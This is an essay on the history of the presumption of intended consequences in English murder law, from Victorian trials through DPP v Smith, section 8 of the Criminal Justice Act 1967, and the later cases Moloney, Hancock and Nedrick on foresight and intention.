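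*Macklin* (1838) made it easier for juries to find murder when no deadly weapon had been used. A group of men had beaten a constable to death without one. Baron Alderson told the jury that if the violence was such that "a rational man would conclude that death must follow", it was reasonable to infer that the attackers intended to kill. He allowed the jury to draw this inference but did not require it, and he limited it to cases where death would look certain to a rational man. The direction was probably fair on those facts, because people who go on beating a helpless man until nobody could expect him to live usually know they are killing him.

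In 1857 a judge gave a direction without those limits at the trial of a ship's captain and two mates for the death of a seaman whom they had treated cruelly over a long period. There was again no deadly weapon, and no open statement of ill will. The judge told jurors to find murder if, "as reasonable men, the prisoners must have anticipated the death". This could mean that the officers were reasonable men and therefore did anticipate the death. It could also be an objective test, met if reasonable men would have anticipated the death, whether or not these three did.

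Defence counsel resisted by appealing to the ordinary meaning of "malice aforethought". One told a jury in 1864 that everyone knew murder was a "diabolical and vindictive predetermination to destroy life". Judges replied that the phrase had a legal meaning, which did not require planning, and that an intention to cause grievous bodily harm was enough. They directed juries on drink as they did in wounding cases. At the 1864 trial of Richard Parker, who had killed his mother after a drunken quarrel, the judge told the jury that drunkenness could not reduce the crime to manslaughter unless Parker "did not know what he was about".

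By the last quarter of the century, judges mostly explained malice in terms of intention, and the presumption of intended consequences had largely absorbed the older presumption of malice. This narrowed murder in one respect, since general wickedness was no longer the main question. But it left juries less room to find that a killing was not murder because the killer was drunk or acted in hot blood.

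### Defendants who could not testify

Until the Criminal Evidence Act of 1898, defendants could not give sworn evidence. Even with a barrister, a man accused of wounding his wife could not testify about why he was holding the knife. Some prisoners made unsworn statements, though after 1836 judges usually allowed this only if the prisoner had no lawyer.

Calling other witnesses was risky too, because it gave the prosecution a right of reply and therefore the last word. Defence counsel often preferred to call none. They brought out helpful facts by cross-examining prosecution witnesses, then used the closing speech to suggest what their client might have been thinking.

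The bar on defendants testifying makes the presumption easier to understand, because a court that cannot question the person who knows most about an intention has to rely heavily on what he did. But the bar also made the presumption much more dangerous. Suppose the tenant with the flowerpot honestly believed that the police had closed the street, but had told nobody else. She could not have given sworn evidence of that belief in an English court in 1850, so the exception "unless the contrary appears" would have helped her little.

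### What historians make of the presumption

Keith Smith, a historian of English criminal law whom Handler quotes, thinks that the presumption "frequently obscured" proof of fault and sometimes replaced it altogether. Judges who could presume intent did not need to work out what it was. Nicola Lacey, a legal theorist, calls the presumption a "crucial bridge" between an earlier confidence that crime could be recognised on sight and the modern idea that guilt depends on a state of mind. Under the presumption, courts could refer to the defendant's state of mind without examining it closely.

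Handler objects that both accounts treat the presumption as a fixed feature of the law. In his account, judges used it pragmatically, applying it when jurors seemed likely to acquit but not when they trusted the jury or felt sorry for the defendant. Arguments over when a defendant could rebut the presumption also forced courts to define intention more precisely, so he thinks it helped the law develop.

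*Mazagora* is good evidence for Smith, since the judges there set aside a clear finding about what the defendant had in mind. But the trials of Janes, Millbank and Inns are hard to explain if the presumption was as strong in practice as it looked in the treatises. Handler has the better account of what happened in court. His sources are biased, because reporters were more likely to write down a striking direction than a routine one. We know less about the ordinary trials in which nobody mentioned the presumption, which Handler thinks were the majority.

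His account also doesn't make the rule fairer, because if judges could choose when to insist on the presumption, a defendant's chances depended partly on whether the judge liked him.

### The presumption meets the burden of proof

By 1900 the presumption was at the height of its reputation. A leading treatise on evidence called it "one of the most valuable presumptions known to the criminal law". Courtney Kenny, a Cambridge professor, wrote in his widely used textbook that rebutting evidence was so hard to obtain that the presumption was "practically equivalent to a conclusive one". This description of practice was already becoming dated when the third edition appeared in 1907, because defendants had been able to testify for nine years.

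The new Court of Criminal Appeal took a milder view in *R v Meade* (1909). It said that a sober man could rebut the presumption "in many ways", but that a drunk man had to show he was incapable of knowing that what he was doing was dangerous. This requirement put a burden on the defendant, and neither the court nor the textbooks had properly explained how he could carry it in a system that presumed him innocent.

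The House of Lords had to face the question in *Woolmington v. DPP* (1935). Reginald Woolmington was a 21-year-old farm worker whose wife had left him after three months of marriage. According to the judgment, on the morning of 10 December 1934 he took a gun from his employer's barn, sawed off the barrels, loaded it with the only two cartridges there and hung it from his shoulder under his coat. He cycled to the house where his wife was staying and asked her to come back. A neighbour heard a shot and saw him ride away. When the police charged him that evening, he said "I done it" and that he supposed it was jealousy.

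Unlike the Victorian defendants, Woolmington could give his own account. He told the jury that he had meant to frighten his wife by threatening to kill himself, and that the gun went off by accident as he brought it out to show her. If that was true, he never decided to fire, and the jury could not infer his intention from the shot.

The first jury could not agree. At the second trial the judge said that once the prosecution had proved that Violet Woolmington died at her husband's hands, the law presumed murder unless he could "satisfy a jury" that the killing was an accident or only manslaughter. This put the burden of persuasion on him, so jurors who could not decide whether to believe him had to convict him of murder, which carried the death sentence. The jury convicted him, and the Court of Criminal Appeal dismissed his appeal.

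The judge had taken his words almost directly from Foster's treatise of 1762, which textbooks had been copying ever since. Lord Sankey, the Lord Chancellor, pointed out that Foster had cited no earlier authority for the rule and had not stated it in deciding a case. He suggested that Foster was only describing a stage in the trial. If the prosecution proves that the prisoner consciously killed someone, and nothing else appears, the jury "may, not must", find him guilty of murder. This reading is generous, because Foster's passage says the prisoner must "satisfactorily" prove his excuse. Lord Sankey seems to have known that, since he added that Foster was wrong if he meant more than this.

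The Lords quashed the conviction. Lord Sankey called the prosecution's duty to prove guilt the "one golden thread" running through English criminal law, subject to exceptions for insanity and for statutes that provide otherwise. A defendant is entitled to an acquittal if the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt about whether he killed intentionally, and he does not have to convince the jury that the killing was unintentional.

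*Woolmington* concerned the old presumption of malice, but its reasoning applies equally to the presumption that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts. A judge who told jurors that the defendant had to disprove intent would make the same mistake. After 1935 judges could safely treat the presumption only as a permissive inference, or at most as a rule that shifted the burden of producing evidence.

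Lord Sankey said who had to prove malice, but not how much a killer must have foreseen. A court could therefore still get round the decision. It could leave the whole burden of proof on the prosecution but make it easier to meet, by holding that a person has the intent for murder whenever an ordinary person would have expected death or serious injury.

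## DPP v Smith: the ordinary person's foresight taken as the defendant's intent

Both sides in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1960) accepted that, after *Woolmington*, the prosecution had to prove malice, but they disagreed about what malice was. The prosecution said that Jim Smith was guilty of murder if an ordinary person would have expected his driving to cause serious injury. His lawyers said that the jury had to be sure he expected it himself.

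### The death of PC Meehan

On the evening of 2 March 1960, Smith was driving through Woolwich, in south-east London, with a man named Artus. The boot and back of the car held sacks of scaffolding clips that the two men had just stolen. According to the House of Lords judgment, a policeman directing traffic held up the car, and PC Leslie Meehan, who knew Smith, came to the driver's window. Meehan probably noticed the sacks, because he told Smith to pull over. Smith began to do so, with Meehan walking beside the car, and then accelerated.

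The car had no running board, but Meehan held on for about 130 yards. The Court of Criminal Appeal later said this took "ten seconds", which would make the average speed about 27 miles an hour. Witnesses' estimates ranged from 20 to 60 miles an hour, and several saw the car zigzag or swerve. Meehan's body struck three oncoming cars before he fell under a fourth, which crushed his skull.

Smith turned into a side street, where he and Artus threw out the sacks. He then went back. A constable testified that Smith asked whether Meehan was dead, said he "wouldn't do it for the world", and added, "I only wanted to shake him off." Smith denied saying the last sentence. After his arrest, he said he had not meant to kill Meehan but had not wanted him to find the stolen goods.

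Smith's first defence to the jury was that he had not known Meehan was on the car until Meehan fell off, and that the heavy load had made it swerve. This was hard to believe, since Artus had heard him say "Let go, Bert" while the policeman was holding on. His second defence was that he had panicked and never intended serious injury. He agreed that he had not taken his foot off the accelerator, and said, "I never thought of it."

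The prosecution argued that Smith intended to cause grievous bodily harm, which was enough for murder. It did not claim that he meant to kill. If the jury believed that he had panicked, that would weaken the inference that he foresaw such harm. His wish to shake Meehan off raised a separate question of intention, because a driver can want to shake a man off, know that doing so will probably injure him, and still not be trying to injure him.

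### From the trial to the House of Lords

The trial judge, Mr Justice Donovan, told jurors that Smith might well have wanted only to shake Meehan off, but that if a reasonable man would have realised that this was likely to cause serious harm, they "may infer" that Smith intended it. This allowed jurors to draw the inference without requiring it, but his final direction left them no such choice. Smith was guilty of murder if he "must as a reasonable man have contemplated" that grievous bodily harm was likely, and only of manslaughter if he could not, as a reasonable man, have contemplated it.

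On 7 April the jury convicted Smith of capital murder, which under the Homicide Act 1957 covered killing a police officer on duty, and the judge sentenced him to death. In May the Court of Criminal Appeal substituted manslaughter and ten years' imprisonment. It said that jurors who thought Smith had deliberately driven Meehan against the oncoming cars could obviously infer that he intended serious injury. But if Smith had only swerved to shake Meehan off, or might not have realised the danger in those ten seconds, the inference was much less clear, and Donovan should have left it to the jury.

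The Attorney-General certified that the case raised a point of exceptional public importance, which allowed the prosecution to appeal to the House of Lords. The Lords heard argument over five days and restored the conviction for capital murder on 28 July. Viscount Kilmuir, the Lord Chancellor, gave the only reasoned speech, and the other four judges each agreed in a sentence. Smith was not hanged; Cline's *Letter of the Law*, written shortly afterwards, reported that he was to receive a reprieve.

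### Lord Kilmuir's reasoning

Lord Kilmuir objected first that, under a subjective test, a man who claimed not to have thought about the consequences would escape a murder conviction if the jury considered that his claim might well be true. He thought this obviously departed far from what courts had always done.

In his view the jury first had to decide whether the accused was "unlawfully and voluntarily doing something to someone". The act had to be aimed at a person, which excluded ordinary careless and dangerous driving from murder. A motorist who takes a bend too fast and kills a pedestrian has not aimed the act at anybody, whereas Smith was trying to get Meehan off the car.

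Trying to shake someone off would satisfy this requirement, so although it sounds like a requirement of purpose, it does not require a purpose to injure him. Taken literally, it also produces odd results. The tenant who pushes her flowerpot into a carnival crowd for the insurance money knows she will hit somebody but has not aimed at anyone. She might fall outside Lord Kilmuir's rule despite having oblique intention, while a driver too frightened to think would fall within it.

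The accused also had to be responsible for his actions, meaning that he could form an intent, was not insane and did not have diminished responsibility (a partial defence to murder for people with an abnormality of mind). If he was, "it matters not what the accused in fact contemplated as the probable result". The only remaining question was whether grievous bodily harm was the natural and probable result of the act, and the only test was what "the ordinary, responsible man" would have contemplated in the circumstances.

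Lord Kilmuir still took some account of the defendant's mind, because he judged the act in the circumstances that the accused knew about. If Smith had not known that Meehan was on the car, his first defence would have succeeded, and the tenant who believes that the police have closed the street could likewise say that she knew of nobody below. But the accused could no longer rely on having failed to work out where the facts he knew would lead. A driver who knew about the policeman and the traffic could not defend himself by saying that he had not realised the traffic put the policeman in danger.

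The Court of Criminal Appeal had complained that Donovan mentioned the presumption of intent without telling jurors that it was rebuttable. Lord Kilmuir replied that only proof of insanity, diminished responsibility or incapacity to form an intent could rebut it. Smith relied on none of these, so Kilmuir saw nothing for Donovan to explain. He also rejected the lower court's distinction between serious harm that was certain to follow and serious harm that was only likely, holding that a "real probability" was enough.

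The presumption had therefore become conclusive for any defendant with the necessary capacity. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that of every 100 drivers who do what Smith did, 95 realise they will probably cause serious injury and 5 are too frightened to think. The driving is strong evidence of foresight, and jurors who hear nothing else could reasonably infer it. But under Lord Kilmuir's rule all 100 are guilty of murder if the policeman dies, including the 5, even if the jury believes they were too frightened to think.

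Like any conclusive presumption, the one in Smith changed the crime itself, making the ordinary person's foresight part of the definition of murder instead of evidence of the defendant's intent. In a case note published in May 1961, Emmerson described the mistake as confusing the evidence of intention with what that evidence proves.

Lord Kilmuir thought judges might do well to stop mentioning the presumption to juries, because talk of a "rebuttable" "presumption of law" would only confuse them. He preferred to ask directly about the reasonable man. Australian judges had already given similar advice, but their concern was that the presumption would distract jurors from what the defendant really intended.

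Another part of Lord Kilmuir's speech helped defendants. Donovan, following older cases, had told the jury that grievous bodily harm included any harm that seriously interfered with a person's health or comfort for a time. Lord Kilmuir held that "grievous" means "really serious". The narrower meaning mattered more under an objective test, because an ordinary person can expect many assaults to cause serious discomfort. It made no difference to Smith, because Lord Kilmuir thought anyone must have expected very serious harm to a man thrown from a moving car into traffic.

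### The authorities behind the objective test

Lord Kilmuir said that the objective test "has always been the law", but he cited only a few authorities, which vary in strength. The nineteenth-century cases were much less consistent than his claim suggests. Some judges had told juries to look for a "positive intention", and in *Meade* the Court of Criminal Appeal had said that a sober man could rebut the presumption in many ways.

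He took his general principle from *The Common Law* (1881) by Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American lawyer who later joined the U.S. Supreme Court. Holmes argued that to foresee something is to picture the future on the basis of what one knows about the present. A court should therefore ask what facts the defendant knew, and then what general experience would lead a prudent person to expect from them. Whether "this very criminal" expected it was irrelevant. Holmes thought the criminal law existed mainly to prevent harmful conduct, so it could hold everybody to a common standard even if some people found it hard to meet.

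Holmes's theory of criminal liability is coherent. He said openly that the law "will not inquire" whether the killer foresaw the death, so he did not need to claim that the killer intended it. The passage also describes an act that "will very certainly cause death", whereas Lord Kilmuir applied it to a real probability of serious injury. So even someone who accepts Holmes's approach need not accept the result in *Smith*.

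*R v Faulkner* (1877) is an odd case to rely on. A sailor went to steal rum from a ship's cargo and was holding a lighted match when he tapped the cask. The rum caught fire and the ship burned. Chief Baron Palles, an Irish judge, said that the law treats a person who wilfully commits a crime as intending all its probable consequences, whether or not he foresaw them. But the court quashed the sailor's conviction for arson, and Palles said he made the remark only so that his reasons would not be misunderstood. His rule would also make a thief an arsonist if the theft was likely to start a fire, which goes further than Lord Kilmuir wanted.

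In *R v Lumley* (1911), Mr Justice Avory told a jury to convict of murder if the accused contemplated death or grievous bodily harm as likely, or "must as a reasonable man have contemplated" it. Donovan used nearly the same words in *Smith*. Avory's direction has the same ambiguity as the 1857 direction about the ship's officers, and it was only one judge's direction at a trial.

*R v Philpot* (1912) supports Lord Kilmuir much better. Philpot had strangled his wife, and told the jury that something seemed to snap in his head and that it felt like holding a powerful electric battery he could not let go of. The jury found that he was sane and had acted in a fit of temper, but the foreman added that they believed "unanimously and emphatically" that he did not realise the consequences of what he was doing. The judge told them that a man is held to intend the consequences of his act and sent them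 back to reconsider. They then convicted him of murder.

The Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the conviction. It said the jurors must have meant that Philpot failed to realise the consequences because he had lost his temper, which did not excuse him. *Woolmington* does not refute this reasoning, because it concerned who has to prove malice, not what malice is, which was the question in *Philpot*. But *Philpot*, like Mary Mazagora's case a century earlier, shows what is wrong with the rule, because the jury had worked out what was in the prisoner's mind and the judge told them it made no difference.

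The most recent authority was *R v Ward* (1956), about the death of a child. Lord Goddard, then Lord Chief Justice, said that what a reasonable man would contemplate was "the only measure that can be brought to bear", and that a murder verdict was justified if any reasonable person "must have known" that the act would cause grievous bodily harm. The Court of Criminal Appeal in *Smith* had relied on the word "would" to limit *Ward* to harm that was certain. Lord Kilmuir pointed out that the trial judge in *Ward* had said "likely", and that the appeal court had approved his direction. Lord Kilmuir read the case better, but that only shows how far the English courts had already moved towards an objective test by 1956.

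Lord Kilmuir thought that only *R v Vamplew* (1862), in which a girl of thirteen was accused of poisoning a baby, could possibly count against his view. Chief Baron Pollock had told the jury in that case that nobody could commit murder without being conscious that the act was likely to cause death. Lord Kilmuir answered that the real issue was whether the girl was mature enough to be guilty. That was probably the main issue at her trial, but Pollock stated the requirement for adults as well as children.

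### Two cases that stood in the way

*Steane*, the case of the broadcaster who said he had acted to protect his family, was a more serious obstacle. In it, Lord Goddard had held that jurors had to acquit if they were in doubt about intent after hearing all the evidence. Lord Kilmuir called it "a very special case". Steane was charged with acting "with intent to assist the enemy", and Lord Kilmuir thought this charge required the prosecution to prove an actual intent, or desire, "over and above the presumed intent".

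This distinction has some merit, because helping an enemy is a further aim that a broadcaster may not have, while injury is the direct result of throwing a man off a car. But Lord Kilmuir had said at the start of his speech that the appeal also raised the question of how to direct juries under section 18 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861. That section punishes wounding "with intent to do grievous bodily harm", which has the same form as the charge against Steane. It is hard to see why "with intent to" should require a real intention in one offence but only a presumed one in the other.

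The Court of Criminal Appeal had also copied a passage, apparently word for word, from Lord Denning's 1950 judgment in *Hosegood v Hosegood*. Lord Denning had said that people usually foresee the natural consequences of their acts, so it is generally reasonable to infer that they foresaw and intended them, but that nobody should draw the inference when the facts show it to be wrong. *Hosegood* was a matrimonial case about whether a husband's bad conduct amounted to deserting his wife. Lord Kilmuir said that desertion required an overall intention to end the marriage, but that murder required no such overall intention, so a desire to escape, for example, was no defence.

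He was right about escape, because people who injure a policeman to get away may fully intend the injury. But Lord Denning had been describing how anyone infers intention from conduct, and his reasoning does not depend on marriage. Lord Denning was one of the five judges in *Smith*, as was Lord Goddard, who had decided both *Steane* and *Ward*. Neither explained how he reconciled his earlier words with the new rule.

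### Should a killer who did not think escape a murder conviction?

Lord Kilmuir worried that Smith could easily claim he never thought of the consequences, since nobody else could know what went through his head in those ten seconds. The defence would also be most plausible for violent and impulsive people, because they are the least likely to stop and think.

Failing to think about a danger is arguably sometimes as bad as deciding not to care about it. A driver who knows that a man is clinging to his car in traffic, and gives no thought to what will happen to him, seems to value the man's life about as little as a driver who considers the danger and carries on. Being too absorbed in his own escape seems a poor reason to treat the first driver more leniently.

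The usual answer to the practical worry is that jurors may disbelieve the defendant. Donovan had made much the same point before he became a judge. Cline quoted evidence that Donovan and Gerald Gardiner, another leading barrister, had given to the Royal Commission on Capital Punishment about a decade earlier. They wanted to limit murder to cases where the accused intended to kill, and did not think juries "would be slow to find such intention" where they should.

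Smith's jury had plenty of reason to disbelieve him. He had stolen goods to hide, he apparently told the policeman to let go, and he swerved in front of oncoming cars. A jury that had to decide what he actually foresaw could well have convicted him of murder. If jurors had thought he might have been too frightened to realise the danger, they would still have convicted him of manslaughter, for which the Court of Criminal Appeal gave him ten years.

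The moral argument is harder to answer, but it supports a wider definition of murder and does not show that the thoughtless driver intended anything. The *Model Penal Code* has a wider definition, which treats a reckless killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. But the killer must still have been aware of the risk, so someone who never thought of it would not be guilty of murder under that definition.

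The objective test also applied to people who were neither lying nor callous. A defendant of low intelligence might know all the facts and still be slower than an ordinary person to foresee the consequences. Unless he was insane or had diminished responsibility, the jury had to hold him to a standard of foresight he could not meet, and convict him of murder even if they were sure he had not foreseen them.

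Academic lawyers had attacked the presumption well before 1960. Emmerson cited a 1953 textbook by Glanville Williams, a leading English writer on criminal law. Williams called his article on *Smith* "Constructive Malice Revived". Constructive malice had made some killings murder even without an intention to kill or seriously injure, for instance when the death happened during another serious crime. Parliament had abolished the rule in 1957, and Williams's title suggests that the Lords had brought it back by interpretation.

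In November 1960 an MP asked the Home Secretary, R. A. Butler, whether he would confine murder to acts done with intent to kill. Butler replied that he was not contemplating such legislation (Hansard, *HC Deb 24 November 1960 vol 630 c122W*). Parliament did not pass a statute reversing *Smith* until 1967.

### Australia refuses to follow

Australian judges had distrusted the presumption for years. In *Stapleton v The Queen* (1952) the High Court called it "seldom helpful and always dangerous". Five years later the court considered the case of Eugene Smyth, whom a Sydney jury had convicted of murder. Smyth had hit Joseph Cahill several times with a wrench and claimed self-defence. The trial judge told jurors that if grievous bodily harm was a natural and probable consequence of what Smyth did, "then the law is that he is presumed to have intended those very consequences."

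The High Court of Australia held that this direction was wrong in law. It found Lord Goddard's ruling in *Ward* hard to reconcile with his earlier statement in *Steane*, and it preferred *Steane*. But it refused Smyth permission to appeal, because any reasonable jury, properly directed, would have inferred that he intended serious injury when he struck those blows.

*Smyth* is a useful comparison because it separates two questions that the Lords treated as one, whether an objective test is right and whether the evidence proves intention. The test may be wrong even when the evidence is overwhelming. If Lord Kilmuir thought that Smith must have known what he was doing, he could have said so without making Smith's knowledge irrelevant.

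News of the English decision went down badly in the High Court. One of the associates of Sir Owen Dixon, the Chief Justice, remembered Justice Fullagar coming into Dixon's chambers and saying, "they're hanging men for manslaughter in England now". (Smith had in fact escaped hanging, but only through the reprieve.)

The High Court of Australia rejected *Smith* in *Parker v The Queen* in May 1963. Dixon had for many years followed English decisions even when he preferred the Australian reasoning, because he wanted the common law to be the same in both countries. But in *Parker* he wrote that some of the propositions in *Smith* were "misconceived and wrong", and that "Smith's Case should not be used as authority in Australia at all". He dissented on the outcome of Parker's appeal, but the other judges had authorised him to speak for them on this point.

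Josev (2019), in *Parker v The Queen and Dixon's Diminishing Confidence in the Privy Council*, describes the passage as barely concealing Dixon's anger. He was angry with the judges in London for other reasons besides *Smith*, including how they handled Australian constitutional appeals, so one should not read *Parker* purely as a judgment on the law of intent. Still, he chose this subject for the break, and he had opposed the presumption long before *Smith*.

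Parker then appealed to the Privy Council, the court in London that still heard final appeals from Australia. In *Parker v The Queen* (1964), the court considered whether the trial judge should have let the jury consider provocation, and sent the case back for a manslaughter verdict or a new trial. Dixon's rejection of *Smith* remained in place.

### Whether *Smith* had ever been right

The Privy Council addressed the question directly in 1987, in *Frankland and Another v Regina*, an appeal by two men convicted of murder in the Isle of Man. The English statute that reversed *Smith* did not apply on the island, which has its own legislature and passed an equivalent only in 1983. According to the law reporters' summary, ICLR's *Frankland v The Queen*, the juries had received directions based on an objective test, and the Privy Council had to decide whether those directions were wrong.

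House of Lords decisions do not bind Manx courts, but the Privy Council said these courts should generally follow them. It allowed exceptions for a contrary Manx statute, a clear contrary Manx decision or, unusually, some local condition that justified a different rule. It added that Lords decisions were especially persuasive because the House of Lords and the Privy Council had largely the same judges. This reasoning seemed to leave little room for rejecting *Smith*.

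The Privy Council held that the objective test of intent had no place in the Manx law of murder even before the 1983 Act, because *Smith* had misstated the common law when it laid down that test. On this view, Donovan had misdirected the jury and the Court of Criminal Appeal had been right to quash the murder conviction. The Privy Council could not formally overrule the House of Lords, but its ruling contradicts Lord Kilmuir's claim that the test had always been the law. *Philpot* still poses a difficulty for the Privy Council's view, because an English appeal court upheld a murder conviction there after the jury found that the killer did not realise what he was doing.

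## Section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967 and what English courts made of it

In 1967 Parliament abolished the objective test of intent that the House of Lords had laid down in *Smith*. Lord Bridge wrote in the House of Lords in 1985 that *Smith* was "never popular with the profession", and he had heard that many trial judges ignored it.

The reform began with the Law Commission's report *Imputed Criminal Intent*, dated 28 February 1967. (To impute an intent is to attribute it to a person who may not have had it.) Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, described the report in a written answer on 10 May (Hansard, 1967). The commission wanted Parliament to reverse *Smith* and apply a subjective test to murder and every other offence that depends on intent or foresight. The government agreed and promised to amend the Criminal Justice Bill.

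According to Hansard, the House of Lords, acting as a legislative chamber, had added the clause by 8 June. The Commons accepted it on 26 July after a debate of a few lines in Hansard. Dick Taverne explained for the government that the clause reversed *Smith*, and Quintin Hogg spoke only to agree. As Lord Hailsham, Hogg later sat as a judge in two of the cases that dealt with questions the clause left undecided.

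Jenkins had also said that "wider recommendations concerning the nature of intent in murder" needed further consideration. The commission had proposed that murder should require an intent to kill. The prosecution never claimed that Smith meant to kill PC Meehan, so under that proposal he could not have been convicted of murder on the case it brought. Parliament did not adopt the proposal, and an intent to cause really serious injury is still enough for murder in England. When the Attorney-General listed the commission's reports in June 1969, in an answer printed in Hansard (1969), he recorded this one as implemented only "in part".

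### What the words of section 8 do

Section 8 of the UK Parliament's *Criminal Justice Act 1967* is headed "Proof of criminal intent" and has two paragraphs. Under paragraph (a), a court or jury "shall not be bound in law to infer" that a person intended or foresaw a result "by reason only of its being a natural and probable consequence" of what he did. Under paragraph (b), it must decide whether he did intend or foresee the result "by reference to all the evidence", drawing the inferences that seem proper in the circumstances. The section applies to any offence and binds magistrates as well as juries.

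The words "not be bound in law to infer" free jurors from having to draw the inference but still allow them to draw it. If the tenant pushes her flowerpot into a carnival crowd, jurors may conclude from the push and the crowd that she knew she would hit someone, but the judge cannot tell them that they must. The section therefore removes the conclusive presumption in *Smith* while leaving a permissive inference in place. The wording also seems to rule out weaker mandatory presumptions, because a rule that jurors must find intent unless the defendant answers the presumption still binds them whenever she stays silent.

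Despite the word "only", section 8 does not require further evidence before jurors can infer intent. If the tenant offers no explanation and nothing else suggests one, the natural and probable consequence of her act may be enough to make them sure. In *Moloney* Lord Bridge said that section 8 left courts free to return to the law before *Smith*, and he chose Lord Goddard's judgment in *Steane*, the case of the wartime broadcaster, as the clearest statement of it. On that view, a jury that hears no other explanation "may" find intent from the natural consequence of the act.

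Other findings can make the inference of intent irresistible. Lord Bridge thought that if the soldier in *Moloney* realised that his gun was pointing at his stepfather's head, the jury was "bound to convict him of murder". This is consistent with section 8 because the jury would be relying on what the soldier knew, as well as on the usual effect of a shotgun fired from six feet away.

"Intended or foresaw" refers to two states of mind. Parliament needed both verbs because some offences require intention and others require only foresight of a risk. Lord Bridge warned against treating them as synonyms, and the trial in *Moloney* shows how easily this can happen. After four hours the jury returned to ask for "clarification of intent". The judge repeated the language of paragraph (b), telling them to decide whether the soldier "did intend or foresee that result". He then said they had to be satisfied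 of an intent to kill or seriously injure, but he had already suggested to confused jurors that foresight might be enough. They convicted the soldier of murder about an hour later.

In *R v Woollin*, the prosecution later tried to use the phrase "all the evidence" to widen the law of murder. It argued that telling jurors how much foresight they needed to find would stop them from considering everything else. Lord Steyn rejected this. He read paragraph (a) as an instruction to the judge and paragraph (b) as a reminder that the jury must take all relevant evidence into account, which jurors can still do when they are told what degree of foresight is required.

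### The boy in *R v Wallett*

The first case to apply the section was *R v Wallett* (1968), a homicide appeal. The ICLR report describes the defendant as a "stupid and backward boy". The trial judge had told the jury that the test was what an ordinary person would foresee from the act, and the issue on appeal was whether this was a misdirection.

Such a direction is hard to reconcile with section 8. What an ordinary person would foresee is still useful evidence of what a defendant foresaw, because most defendants notice what most people notice. But that reasoning is weakest for a boy with a limited understanding of the world. Under section 8, the jury has to consider his limitations as part of "all the evidence" when deciding whether he foresaw what an ordinary person would have foreseen.

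### How much foresight is enough?

Section 8 governs how the prosecution proves intent, but it does not define intent. Suppose the jurors have considered all the evidence and are sure that the tenant thought she would probably hit someone, although she wanted only the insurance money. They have done everything section 8 requires but still do not know whether she intended to hit anyone.

The case of Mrs Hyam, whose fire killed two children, raised this problem in 1974. Mr Justice Ackner told the jury in writing that the prosecution had established the necessary intent if she knew that death or serious injury was "highly probable", and that it did not matter if, as she said, her motive was to frighten the children's mother. The jury convicted her of murder.

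This test was subjective, so it complied with section 8, but it was still severe. Of the 100 imaginary drivers who do what Smith did, the 5 who are too frightened to think avoid a murder conviction under section 8. If foresight of a probable injury counts as intent, the other 95 are still guilty of murder, as they were under *Smith*.

The House of Lords upheld Mrs Hyam's conviction by three to two, but the three judges in the majority disagreed about why. Lord Hailsham said that foreseeing a result as highly probable was not the same as intending it, but that an intention to expose somebody to a serious risk of death or serious injury was also enough for murder. Viscount Dilhorne thought that knowledge of a high probability was enough for murder, even if it did not prove an intent to injure. Lord Cross declined to choose between his colleagues' views. Lord Diplock came closest to equating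 foresight with intention, although he dissented. He saw no legal difference between wanting an evil result and knowing that it was likely, but thought that the harm had to be likely to kill.

Lord Steyn later described the law of murder after *Hyam* as being "in a state of disarray". *Archbold*, the practitioners' manual that judges carried from court to court, then made matters worse by stating that a man intends a consequence if he desires it or foresees that it will probably happen, and that either is enough without the other. *Archbold* put this definition in inverted commas, although it was not quoting anyone.

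### *Moloney* and the return of "natural consequence"

The judge in *Moloney* read the *Archbold* definition to the jury. When the soldier appealed, the Court of Appeal was prepared to accept that, in the ordinary sense of deciding to bring about a result, he "never intended to kill or cause serious bodily injury". It still upheld the murder conviction because the jury could have found that he deliberately fired while the gun was pointing towards his stepfather.

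The House of Lords overturned the conviction and held that foresight of a probable consequence is neither the same as intention nor an alternative to it. Lord Bridge said that foresight "belongs, not to the substantive law, but to the law of evidence". He thought it irrational to define intention by a level of probability, because nobody can measure probability precisely enough in ordinary life to say where the line falls. He said judges should normally leave the word "intent" unexplained and trust the jury's good sense. He also wanted lawyers to speak of inferences rather than presumptions.

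In the rare cases where jurors needed more help, he proposed asking them whether death or serious injury was a "natural consequence" of the act, and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. If they answered yes to both, they could properly infer that the defendant intended it.

The phrase "natural consequence" is surprising in a judgment that otherwise took such care to reject the old presumption. Lord Bridge's second question required the defendant's own foresight, so he was not reviving *Smith*. But he had dropped "probable" from the traditional wording because, in his view, a natural consequence is one that will follow unless something unexpected prevents it, which makes "probable" almost redundant.

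Jurors may not understand "natural" that way. If a flowerpot falls onto a quiet street and strikes a passer-by, the injury is natural in the everyday sense, because nothing strange has to happen for a falling pot to injure someone. On the invented figures used earlier, it happens once in 100 unaimed pushes. A tenant who foresaw that chance foresaw a natural but unlikely injury, and a juror could answer yes to both of Lord Bridge's questions.

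Elsewhere in the same speech, Lord Bridge said the decided cases suggested a much stricter standard. The probability the defendant foresaw had to be "little short of overwhelming" to establish the necessary intent. Unfortunately, he left this out of the questions that judges were supposed to read to juries.

The trial of the striking miners Hancock and Shankland exposed the mistake within a year or so. The judge followed *Moloney* and asked the jurors whether death or serious injury was a natural consequence of pushing concrete off the bridge, and whether the defendants foresaw it as one. The jurors convicted them of murder, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. In 1986 Lord Scarman agreed in the House of Lords that the questions were misleading because they did not mention probability.

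He was reluctant to replace them with a better formula. He wanted judges to explain how probability bears on foresight and intention, but not to specify how probable a consequence must be. This is good advice about evidence, but it does not tell jurors what they have to find. Lord Steyn later imagined a jury asking the judge whether it was enough that the miners foresaw serious injury as probable, or highly probable. Judges had sometimes been advised to reply that "intention" is an ordinary English word, which he thought "surely an unhelpful response to what may be a sensible question".

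### Virtual certainty

The Court of Appeal gave an answer later in 1986 in *Nedrick*, another fatal arson case, whose facts Lord Steyn thought "remarkably similar" to those of *Hyam*. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, proposed a direction for cases where the simple direction is not enough. Under it, jurors may not infer the intention required for murder unless they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this.

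The courts upheld Mrs Hyam's murder conviction but reduced Nedrick's to manslaughter. The outcomes differed because judges had come to understand intention differently, not because Parliament had changed the law of murder. Several judges nevertheless thought that a properly directed jury would have convicted Mrs Hyam anyway.

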